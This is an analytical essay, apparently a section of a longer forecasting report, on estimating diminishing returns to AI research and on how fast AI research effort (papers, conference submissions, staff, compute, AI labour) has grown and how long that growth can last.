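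Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, was an early attempt to estimate diminishing returns in AI research. According to Clancy, it compares research effort with progress in machine learning, a field that Bloom and colleagues had not covered. The thesis predates ChatGPT and most of the growth in AI spending, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Estimating Idea Production*, which Besiroglu later wrote with Erdil and Ho, compares methods for making such estimates and applies them to several kinds of software.

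### How to estimate the exponents

Erdil and colleagues compare four methods. The simplest divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. It estimates only r and is reliable only after a long period of steady growth.

Linear regression can in principle give λ and β as well. Taking logarithms turns Jones's equation into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ · log L − β · log A

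λ and β are now slopes that a standard regression can fit. The method needs frequent measurements, and it fails if technology ever stands still or declines, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression for the US economy.

The other two methods add random elements to the equation. Maximum likelihood finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable, and it works best with a lot of data. Bayesian inference starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. It can work with a single observation, but the starting range then strongly influences the result.

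No method can separate λ from β if effort and technology have both grown at steady rates. Suppose a field's staff and its algorithmic efficiency both grow by 20% a year. Setting both exponents to 1 fits this history perfectly, and so does setting both to 0.5, because in either case the gain from extra staff exactly offsets the rising difficulty. The predictions differ only for events that haven't happened, such as a sudden doubling of staff, which would double the rate of progress if the exponents were 1 and raise it by 41% if they were 0.5.

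Real data are never perfectly steady, but they are steady enough to make estimation difficult. The US series for productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. By a rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues derive, this correlation makes 67 years of data equivalent to about three independent observations, which is very few for an equation with three unknowns. AI researchers usually have shorter series, and in most of them effort and efficiency both rise smoothly.

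### Chess and other software

Stockfish, the open-source chess program, provides the best software data. Erdil and colleagues convert its gains in playing strength into efficiency gains, which gives them 255 observations between 2013 and 2024. They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform, on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor.

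Testing and efficiency didn't rise in step, so maximum likelihood can estimate the two exponents separately, giving a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. On these estimates, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28%. If testing had no effect on progress, a link this strong would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

The link is still weaker than Erdil and colleagues would like. When they fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data and checked it against the rest, it did only slightly better than a version that ignored testing. Causation could also run the other way, since developers may run more tests when the project looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

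The estimated r of 0.83 for chess is much lower than the 2.4 found by dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% a year. If r is 0.83, that growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, and the rest of the gain would have come from an early phase of fast progress that has to fade. A forecaster who used 2.4 would wrongly expect the early pace to last.

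For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for progress, the average time efficiency took to double. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject, and used Bayesian inference to estimate diminishing returns. Two of the four are areas of machine learning, computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The others are SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of constraints.

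| Field | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 1.33 ± 0.82 | 5.42 ± 2.51 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
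| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

The first two rows give standard errors, and the other rows give ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right. The r for the US economy excludes fits with a negative λ.

The separate ranges for λ and β are too wide to be of much use. The ranges for r are much narrower than the starting range of 0.03 to 37.5, so even one observation per field helped. But one observation is too few to test whether the equation fits.

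The high r for SAT solvers shows how much these estimates depend on rough inputs. The published figures imply that the number of authors in that field grew by only about 8% a year, so even moderate progress means high returns. The two-year doubling time is inferred from the two-year doubling of computer chips and a remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months and the number of authors doubled about every thirteen. Counting authors leaves out the compute used for experiments. Erdil and colleagues mention this omission as one way to mismeasure effort. If compute grew faster than the number of authors and contributed to the gains, the true r for all inputs together is lower than 1.4.

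### The leading AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues produced the most recent estimate, in September 2026. They estimate only r, by simple division. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, following Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for language models. Research effort also roughly triples, since staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The result is

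r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They call the calibration very rough, and the other estimates of efficiency growth they list show why. The table applies the same division to each estimate. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text, and the whole process also includes the later stages that make the model useful.

| What the efficiency figure covers | Gain per year | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
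|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure they use | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The bottom row may be worth including, because much of the recent progress in AI came from work done after pretraining, and a forecaster looking for new ideas would want to count it. The effort figures are also weak, though. Companies report their total staff but not how many are researchers, and outsiders don't know how research budgets are split between people, experiments and AI systems that help with the research.

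Measuring effort by total spending would avoid having to weight these inputs, but spending has to be adjusted for prices. Cunningham and colleagues think no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do for other fields, would understate how fast effort has grown, and so overstate r.

Simple division also gives the right r only if technology grows at a steady rate. Division overstates r if growth is slowing, as the chess estimates imply for Stockfish. It understates r if effort has recently sped up and technology hasn't caught up yet, which may now be happening in AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this surge out of their calculation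 because they think such systems still take a small share of research spending.

### Returns when AI systems do the research

Much of the interest in r comes from a different question, which is whether AI progress would speed up by itself if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and the number of AI researchers that the chips can run rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. L in Jones's equation is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to

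A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1, growth speeds up as technology advances. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use evidence on how research effort has improved algorithms to argue that r could be high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. They also find possible ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the compute needed for experiments.

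Eth and Davidson's result does not independently confirm the 2024 survey. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and co-authors, probably those in the table above. In the survey, the r for chess is below 1, but by less than the margin of error, and the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend above and below 1.

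Cunningham and colleagues examine the current situation, in which AI only assists with research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which about 15% more research effort would eventually produce if r is 1. Each one-point improvement can therefore lead to the next only if it raises research effort by about 15%.

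They estimate that AI raises engineers' productivity by about 9% per index point, and they consider even that too high. The estimate comes from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, and from a 16-point rise in the index since AI's benefit to engineers was near zero. However, the threshold for self-sustaining progress depends on r, and a gain of 9% per point would just meet it if r were 1.8 instead of 1. That value is well within the range in the data they list, so their conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself is tentative. They also expect the gain per point to be rising.

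Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the same feedback but gives no estimate of diminishing returns. He assumes that research under any one paradigm has a ceiling, X, and that the pace of progress from a given effort falls as capability x approaches it:

pace ∝ (1 − x/X)^b

Burtsev's exponent β differs from Jones's β, so b stands for it here. His x is a logarithm of research efficiency. On that scale, progress gets harder by the same percentage with every step in Jones's equation, while in Burtsev's model the percentage increases with each step and grows without limit near the ceiling.

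Burtsev sets b to 2, today's capability to 0, the ceiling to 1 and human-level AI to 0.5. With these values, the same effort produces progress a quarter as fast at human level as it does today. Without feedback from AI systems, human-level AI takes 24 years, which he chose to match expert surveys. With feedback, it takes 4.5 to 21 years, depending on how strong he assumes the feedback to be. Burtsev says that no direct empirical estimates constrain these assumptions. His dates illustrate how the model behaves and are not evidence about when the insight will come.

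### The burden of knowledge

Researchers can also look for signs that discoveries take more preparation. According to one theory, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, so people start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. If this "burden of knowledge" is growing in AI, that is one reason to expect β to be positive.

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for signs of this trend in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. One sample has 5,186 papers from twelve long-established journals and conferences, chosen on the assumption that each venue's standards change little over time. A second has 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both samples, and rose faster among the preprints. Earlier research had found the same pattern in mathematics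 and economics.

A commenter objected that publishing norms could explain the trends. Students now have to produce more papers, which they can do by putting their names on each other's work. Longer reference lists may be due to custom. The commenter also suspected that the number of AI papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find if every paper were worth the same.

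The author conceded that the post had overstated its conclusion and that cultural explanations were possible. He still regarded the results as weak support for a view he already held on other evidence, such as the growth of teams on patents, where academic customs matter less. He had not separated first-time authors from established ones, as the earlier studies did, but he thought there was an 80% chance that the trends would hold if he did.

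The test does not estimate λ, β or r, because it includes no measure of progress. It measures the burden of joining an existing line of research, but a missing insight might make much of the existing literature unnecessary. In that case, a growing burden would be weak evidence of how hard the insight is to find. The burden might also be smaller for AI systems that can read the whole literature.

### The dispute over Bloom and colleagues

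Much of the case for diminishing returns in AI relies on analogy with other fields, so criticism of the evidence from those fields matters here too. Bloom and colleagues wrote that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. One objection concerns what they meant by "harder."

Clancy's OECD review illustrates the disagreement with a simplified example. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, so their annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would call this a sign that ideas were getting harder to find, while their critics reply that the same effort kept producing the same gain in bushels.

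This is a case of β = 1, like the cooks who invent one recipe a year, and a forecaster can use the number without settling the wording. But the number depends heavily on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues found a β of 4.5 or 7.2 for corn because the research they counted had grown greatly.

Erdil and colleagues raise a more serious problem with the estimate for the US economy. They could not rule out that λ is zero, meaning that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If it had none, a fit as good as theirs would occur by chance about 13% of the time. λ was negative in 6 of 100 repetitions with resampled data. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers has driven US productivity must believe it for other reasons. Their estimate of r, 0.25, is close to Bloom and colleagues' figure, but only someone who already accepts the equation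 has reason to trust that estimate.

This doesn't mean β is zero, because if effort has no measurable effect, we can't tell from the data whether progress is getting harder. The result weakens the case for using the US economy's value of 0.3 to forecast AI, and it gives somewhat more weight to the estimates for software, where effort has a detectable effect at least in chess.

Productivity statistics can also change for reasons unrelated to ideas. Clancy cites an analysis that attributes part of the US slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving house less. Even if research has become less productive, the cause may be institutional. He mentions an ageing scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic research, and the pressure to collect citations. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* likewise accepts that research spending has grown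 while economic growth has not, but disputes that the cause is inherent in ideas. An institutional cause may not apply to AI, where companies are rapidly expanding their research.

The objection most relevant to a missing insight comes from Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, whom Clancy also discusses. They argue that technology advances mostly by creating new categories, such as the car, rather than by improving old ones, such as the horse. If so, returns can diminish within every technology without diminishing overall.

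Bloom and colleagues' data suggest that research becomes less productive even when researchers can switch to new technologies. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet saving a year of life has taken more and more research. Companies can switch to any profitable technology, and they too need more research to keep their sales growing at the same rate. But sales depend on much besides research, and both series average over many new technologies, so they don't show how much research any single one took.

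### Efficiency gains and rare insights

The AI estimates have the same limitation. Gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 include the switch to the transformer and many small improvements, and r describes their combined effect. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems might quickly get better at work with results that are easy to check, such as making training cheaper, while remaining poor at finding a major breakthrough, such as a method of learning efficiently in new surroundings. They add that progress on easily checked work could lead to a breakthrough, for example if a system trying to raise a benchmark score came across such a method.

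The chess estimates also handle large advances badly. Erdil and colleagues tested their equation on the last 20% of the Stockfish data after fitting it to the first 80%. They made sure that the first 80% included the 2020 jump, because an equation fitted only to earlier years implied that large jumps were almost impossible. Even with the jump included, simulated histories rarely contained another like it.

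Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* presents a model in which roughly one in fifty improvements on a machine-learning benchmark is more than ten times as large as recent ones. If improvements are independent, there is an even chance of at least one such jump in the next 34. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it counts improvements rather than the research behind them. A large jump in a score can also come from using a bigger model, without any new idea.

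In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough raises the ceiling X. If an insight doubled X when capability was halfway to the old ceiling, the same research effort would produce progress more than twice as fast, because the multiplier on progress would rise from (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 to (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56. The model treats difficulty within a paradigm separately from the arrival of a new one. It has no equation for when X rises, so even a perfect measurement of its exponent would not determine when the insight will arrive.

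Clancy describes a 2018 survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists which of two Nobel Prize discoveries was more important. The scientists showed no clear preference for discoveries from recent decades over those from the 1940s, although science had grown enormously in the meantime. This is some evidence that important discoveries take more effort than they used to. But the number of prizes is limited each year, so the survey can't show whether the total number of important discoveries has risen.

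Peter Cauwels and Didier Sornette counted exceptional scientists in physics and the life sciences. Their share of the population rose from 1750 until about 1950 and has fallen since. Clancy notes that recent discoveries may not have had time to win recognition, and that teams now do much of the work that individuals once did. Neither study covers AI or estimates λ, β or r.

AI has had too few large advances to estimate λ, β and δ. Alexander's list has six landmarks since the 1950s, which gives only five intervals for three parameters, even before allowing for luck. The intervals range from about two years to more than forty, and the landmarks vary greatly in size. Research effort also grew during most of that time, so even with a close fit, it would be hard to separate the effect of duplicated research from that of ideas getting harder to find.

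## How fast AI research effort has grown and how long the growth can last

The worked examples used growth rates between 0 and 50% a year. Published growth rates for AI research range from 6% to more than 200% a year, depending on what one counts. A forecaster who measures the wait for an insight in research effort therefore has to choose which data series to use, and that choice can matter more than the choice of model.

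### Papers, conferences and staff

The broadest measure of research effort is the number of papers published. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in English in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Growth averaged 9% a year over that period but had slowed to 6.3% by 2024.

Paper submissions to the big machine-learning conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have grown much faster. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions this year. A forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, lists 5,513 for 2021 and quotes an official email giving 12,107 for 2025. ICML submissions grew by about 35% a year over five years and roughly doubled in the last one, although the 2025 figure leaves out papers rejected before review and the 2026 figure may include them.

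ICLR received 11,672 submissions for 2025, according to the forum user root in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, and 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 (ICLR, 2026). In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the number for 2027 at 60,000. The post also includes a claim that this is more than in all previous years combined. The organisers have not yet confirmed the 60,000 figure.

The number of people doing AI research probably did not triple in a year. In Stanford HAI's own data, conferences' share of AI papers fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, which implies that conference papers overall grew only about 5% a year, though some recent papers may not yet have a venue in the database. Part of the surge at the top three conferences probably came from researchers choosing more prestigious venues. A rejected paper can also be resubmitted to the next conference and counted again.

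Conference attendance is closer to a count of people. NeurIPS attendance grew by an average of 16% a year, from 8,008 in 2017 (NeurIPS, 2025) to about 26,400 in 2025 (Stanford HAI). But attendance also depends on the venue and on whether people can take part online. ICML drew 7,103 people in 2022 and a little over 8,000 in 2025, while its submissions more than doubled. This year it drew about 22,800, and in-person places sold out for the first time.

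The best available figure for the leading companies is still the two- to threefold yearly growth in total staff that Cunningham and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a March 2026 analysis of these companies' job postings, which found a fast increase in sales and similar "go-to-market" roles. If sales staff are growing faster than researchers, the total-staff figure overstates the growth in research staff.

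The last column of the table gives the median wait for an insight as large as the transformer. The calculation assumes that every researcher-year has the same chance of producing the insight, and that effort has grown at the rate shown in each row since 2017 and will keep doing so.

| What one counts | Period | Growth per year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, latest year | 2023–2024 | 6% | 5.8 years |
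| AI papers | 2013–2024 | 9% | 5.1 years |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2017–2025 | 16% | 3.7 years |
| ICML submissions | 2021–2026 | 35% | 2.2 years |
| Staff at leading AI companies | recent years | 100–200% | 0.6–1.0 years |
| ICLR submissions | 2025–2027 | 127% | 0.8 years |
| World's stock of AI chips | since 2022 | 230% | 0.6 years |

If the chance of success depends instead on the percentage increase in total effort, every row gives nine years. The choice of series therefore matters only if we assume that a researcher-year today is as likely to produce the insight as one in 2017, but under that assumption it matters a great deal.

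In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson expected research inputs to keep changing rapidly, as they had in recent years, and tried growth rates from 3% to 21%. The growth rates of paper counts and NeurIPS attendance still fall within that range. All the other rates in the table are above it, and those for the companies are at least five times its upper end.

Papers are a poor guide to what the companies do. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that Stanford HAI lists as notable, but they wrote only 11.5% of the AI papers published in 2024 whose authors' employers are known. They also kept most of their training code private. Nobody knows whether the missing insight will come from a company or a university. Someone who expects it from a company should use company figures, and someone who expects it from a university can stay within Davidson's range.

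### Newcomers and paper inflation

A fast-growing field consists largely of beginners. If nobody leaves and the field grows by 9% a year, 23% of its members have joined in the last three years. The share is 59% if the field grows by 35% a year, and 88% if it doubles every year.

ICLR responded to the growth in submissions by limiting "new authors", people who have never published at a major AI conference, to one paper each for 2027, and everyone else to twenty. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, write that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. In 2026 ICLR had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote about four reviews each. With the same number of reviews per paper and per reviewer, 60,000 papers would require about 55,000 reviewers.

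Growth in headcount overstates growth in effort only while growth is speeding up. Suppose that researchers do half as much useful work in their first three years as they do later. The average researcher then does 70% as much as an experienced one in a field that grows by 35% a year, and 89% as much in a field that grows by 9%. If the growth rate is constant, this percentage is too, so useful effort grows as fast as headcount. But if growth jumps from 9% to 35%, the percentage falls from 89% to 70% over three years, and in that time useful effort grows by 25% a year instead of 35%.

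It is less clear whether inexperience affects the search for a missing insight. Inexperienced people are worse at running large training runs, but a newcomer might be more willing to try an approach that the field has dismissed. Neither ICLR's rules nor the reviewer shortage is evidence about whether newcomers are more willing.

Paper counts can also overstate growth in research effort, because researchers can produce more papers without doing more research. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI makes the problem worse. Part of the growth in submissions between 2025 and 2027 may therefore come from greater use of writing tools.

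Counting only accepted papers doesn't remove this inflation, because when conferences accept a steady share of submissions, the number of accepted papers inflates too. ICML accepted 26.9% of submissions in 2025 and 26.6% in 2026, so accepted papers doubled along with submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that space played a negligible role in deciding which of the 21,575 submissions to accept.

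### Spending on research compute

Spending is harder to inflate than paper counts, but it is easy to include spending that isn't aimed at finding something new. A company's compute bill covers the final training of its models and serving its users as well as research.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate spending on final training runs from other research and development compute at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and its rival Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. The final training runs of released models took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

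The two Chinese figures come from documents the companies filed when they went public. OpenAI's figure is weaker because Epoch AI derived it from reports of the company's total compute expenses and Epoch's own estimates of training costs. The data cover only one period for each company, so they don't give a growth rate.

OpenAI's total compute budget sets an upper bound on how fast its spending on research compute has grown. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the compute that serves users. This is roughly three times its 2025 budget. If all of it were for research, spending on research compute would have grown tenfold from 2024 to 2026, or 3.2-fold a year. If half is for research, the growth is 2.2-fold a year, and if a fifth is, 1.4-fold. Computation grows faster than spending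 because each dollar buys more of it every year. If prices fall about 25% a year, as Davidson assumed, the middle case becomes threefold annual growth in computation, which is close to the growth in the world's stock of chips.

The growth rate of the stock of AI chips, which Stanford HAI publishes, may be a poor measure of growth in research effort, because most of the added chips could be serving users. The company that owns chips also isn't necessarily the one doing research with them. SpaceX, for example, has built data centres and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

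The size of the largest training run can also be a misleading measure of research effort. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. This drop did not mean that OpenAI's research was shrinking, since these runs are a small part of research spending and spending on data centres kept rising.

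Total spending across companies may also overstate the search for new ideas. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip some experiments. To the extent that they do, a dollar spent by a follower is less likely to produce a new idea than a dollar spent by a leader. MiniMax's high share of spending on final training fits this suggestion, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

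### Dividing by researchers' pay

A forecaster who divides research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, has to choose whose wages to use. The choice changes the result a lot in AI, because companies compete hard for a small number of people.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on compute, and a year later spends $2 billion on staff and $6 billion on compute. Over that year, researchers' pay rises by 60%, ordinary graduate pay rises by 4%, and compute gets 25% cheaper. The laboratory then has 25% more staff and four times as much compute.

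| Method | Growth in effort |
|---|---|
| All spending divided by AI researchers' pay | 67% |
| All spending divided by ordinary graduate pay | 156% |
| Staff and compute adjusted separately, weighted ⅓ and ⅔ | 171% |

Dividing all spending by AI researchers' pay gives by far the lowest figure, because it treats compute as if its price had risen as fast as their pay. Dividing by ordinary pay overstates the growth in staff and understates the growth in compute, and the result is close to that of the separate calculation only because these two errors happen to roughly cancel out.

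Even staff spending is an ambiguous measure of research effort. If the company pays more to keep the same people, the rise in pay adds no effort and the forecaster should remove it. If it pays more to attract better people, removing the whole rise also removes a real increase in effort.

### AI systems as research labour

Companies now also get research work from their own AI systems. In principle this work belongs in L, the research effort in Jones's equation, along with human work, but it is hard to decide how much of it to count.

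Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. In a system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, the company reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both findings come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in Claude looking capable.

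The two are compatible. If the 26% now took people no time and they spent all their time on the other 74% of the work, the same staff would finish 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. By the same calculation, Claude would have to lead half of the work before the pace doubled. Supervision takes time, so the true gain from the 26% is probably smaller, unless Claude also does useful work that nobody would have done before.

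Counting the compute that runs AI assistants as research staff gives an absurdly short wait for the insight. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew that fast, and every unit of it were equally likely to produce the insight, the median wait would be about four weeks. But a share can't grow that fast for long, because it can't pass 100%, and an assistant that writes test code doesn't add to the search for the insight the way a new researcher would.

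Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of people could hold research back if AI agents can help with only some parts of it, for instance because they lack "taste".

Suppose researchers spend a third of their time working out new concepts and the rest building and testing, and AI systems can do only the building and testing. Perfect assistance with that work would triple each researcher's output, and further AI labour would not raise it any more. If the tripling takes three years in a field whose staff grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, research effort grows at 57% a year for those three years and then at 20% again. Under the researcher-year assumption, the median wait falls from 3.0 years to 2.1.

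AI labour of this kind therefore raises the level of effort once. After that, effort grows only as fast as the number of people who can think of new concepts. The gain could be smaller still if engineers can't spend their freed time on finding concepts or aren't good at it. If the missing insight needs little building or testing, AI assistance would hardly shorten the search.

If AI systems learn to find new concepts, the number of effective researchers would depend on compute and the quality of the systems, and no longer on how many people a field can train.

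### People, money, chips and electricity

Without AI researchers of that kind, the number of people doing AI research can't keep growing at 35% a year, the recent growth rate of ICML submissions, for much more than a decade. Stanford HAI counts about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025, excluding China. At 35% growth a year, that number would increase tenfold by 2033 and reach 52 million around 2040. At 9%, it would increase tenfold by 2052. Stanford HAI's count is more than twenty times the 2019 count that Davidson cites because it includes many more kinds of work.

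The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This could leave more researchers far from the laboratories with the most compute, though it doesn't reduce the number of researchers in the world.

Money sets a tighter limit. If OpenAI's compute bill kept tripling every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would be $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029. In 2032 it would pass the $20 trillion a year that Erdil thinks AI must earn before it takes over all remote work. Long before then, either AI would have to earn a large part of the world's income or the tripling would have to stop. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI earning that much, since higher output can pay for more compute.

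Nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and running them takes a lot of electricity. Stanford HAI puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, data centres would need about 1,060 gigawatts after three years. If efficiency doubled every two years, they would still need about 375 gigawatts, more than twelve times New York State's peak use. Three more years of growth at the current rate therefore looks difficult, and ten more years looks impossible.

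The companies can also choose to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, according to The Rundown AI, a newsletter. Two weeks is about 4% of a year's work, and the pause covered only part of the company's research. The newsletter also reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its AI systems adds roughly 20% to the compute they use, though this varies widely between kinds of work. On a fixed compute budget, that would leave room for 17% less AI labour, which a company whose compute triples every year would make up in two months.

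In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. If pauses like this lengthen or spread to other companies, the forecaster should stop extrapolating past growth and use the longer waits that a halt in growth implies. But a halt in training the largest models could also free people and chips for other research, in which case it would slow the search for the missing insight less than it slows the company's model development.

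### When growth might slow

Forecasts of when the growth ends are decades apart. Demski expects that companies won't be able to keep multiplying their computing budgets much beyond about 2030, which roughly agrees with the arithmetic on OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 predicts that training compute will return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long". Construction has run ahead of the size of training runs, so training runs could catch up quickly, and growth could speed up before it slows.

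Data may run short around the same time. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI projections that developers will use up the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing view from Ho and colleagues, that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, so data need not hold progress back.

At the other extreme, Davidson's 2021 illustration has the number of researchers growing until 2100. His lowest rates, 3 and 4.3% a year, could plausibly last that long, but rates of 35% or more could not. Anyone who uses one of the fast series should therefore assume that the growth ends within about ten years, which makes a very long wait more likely.
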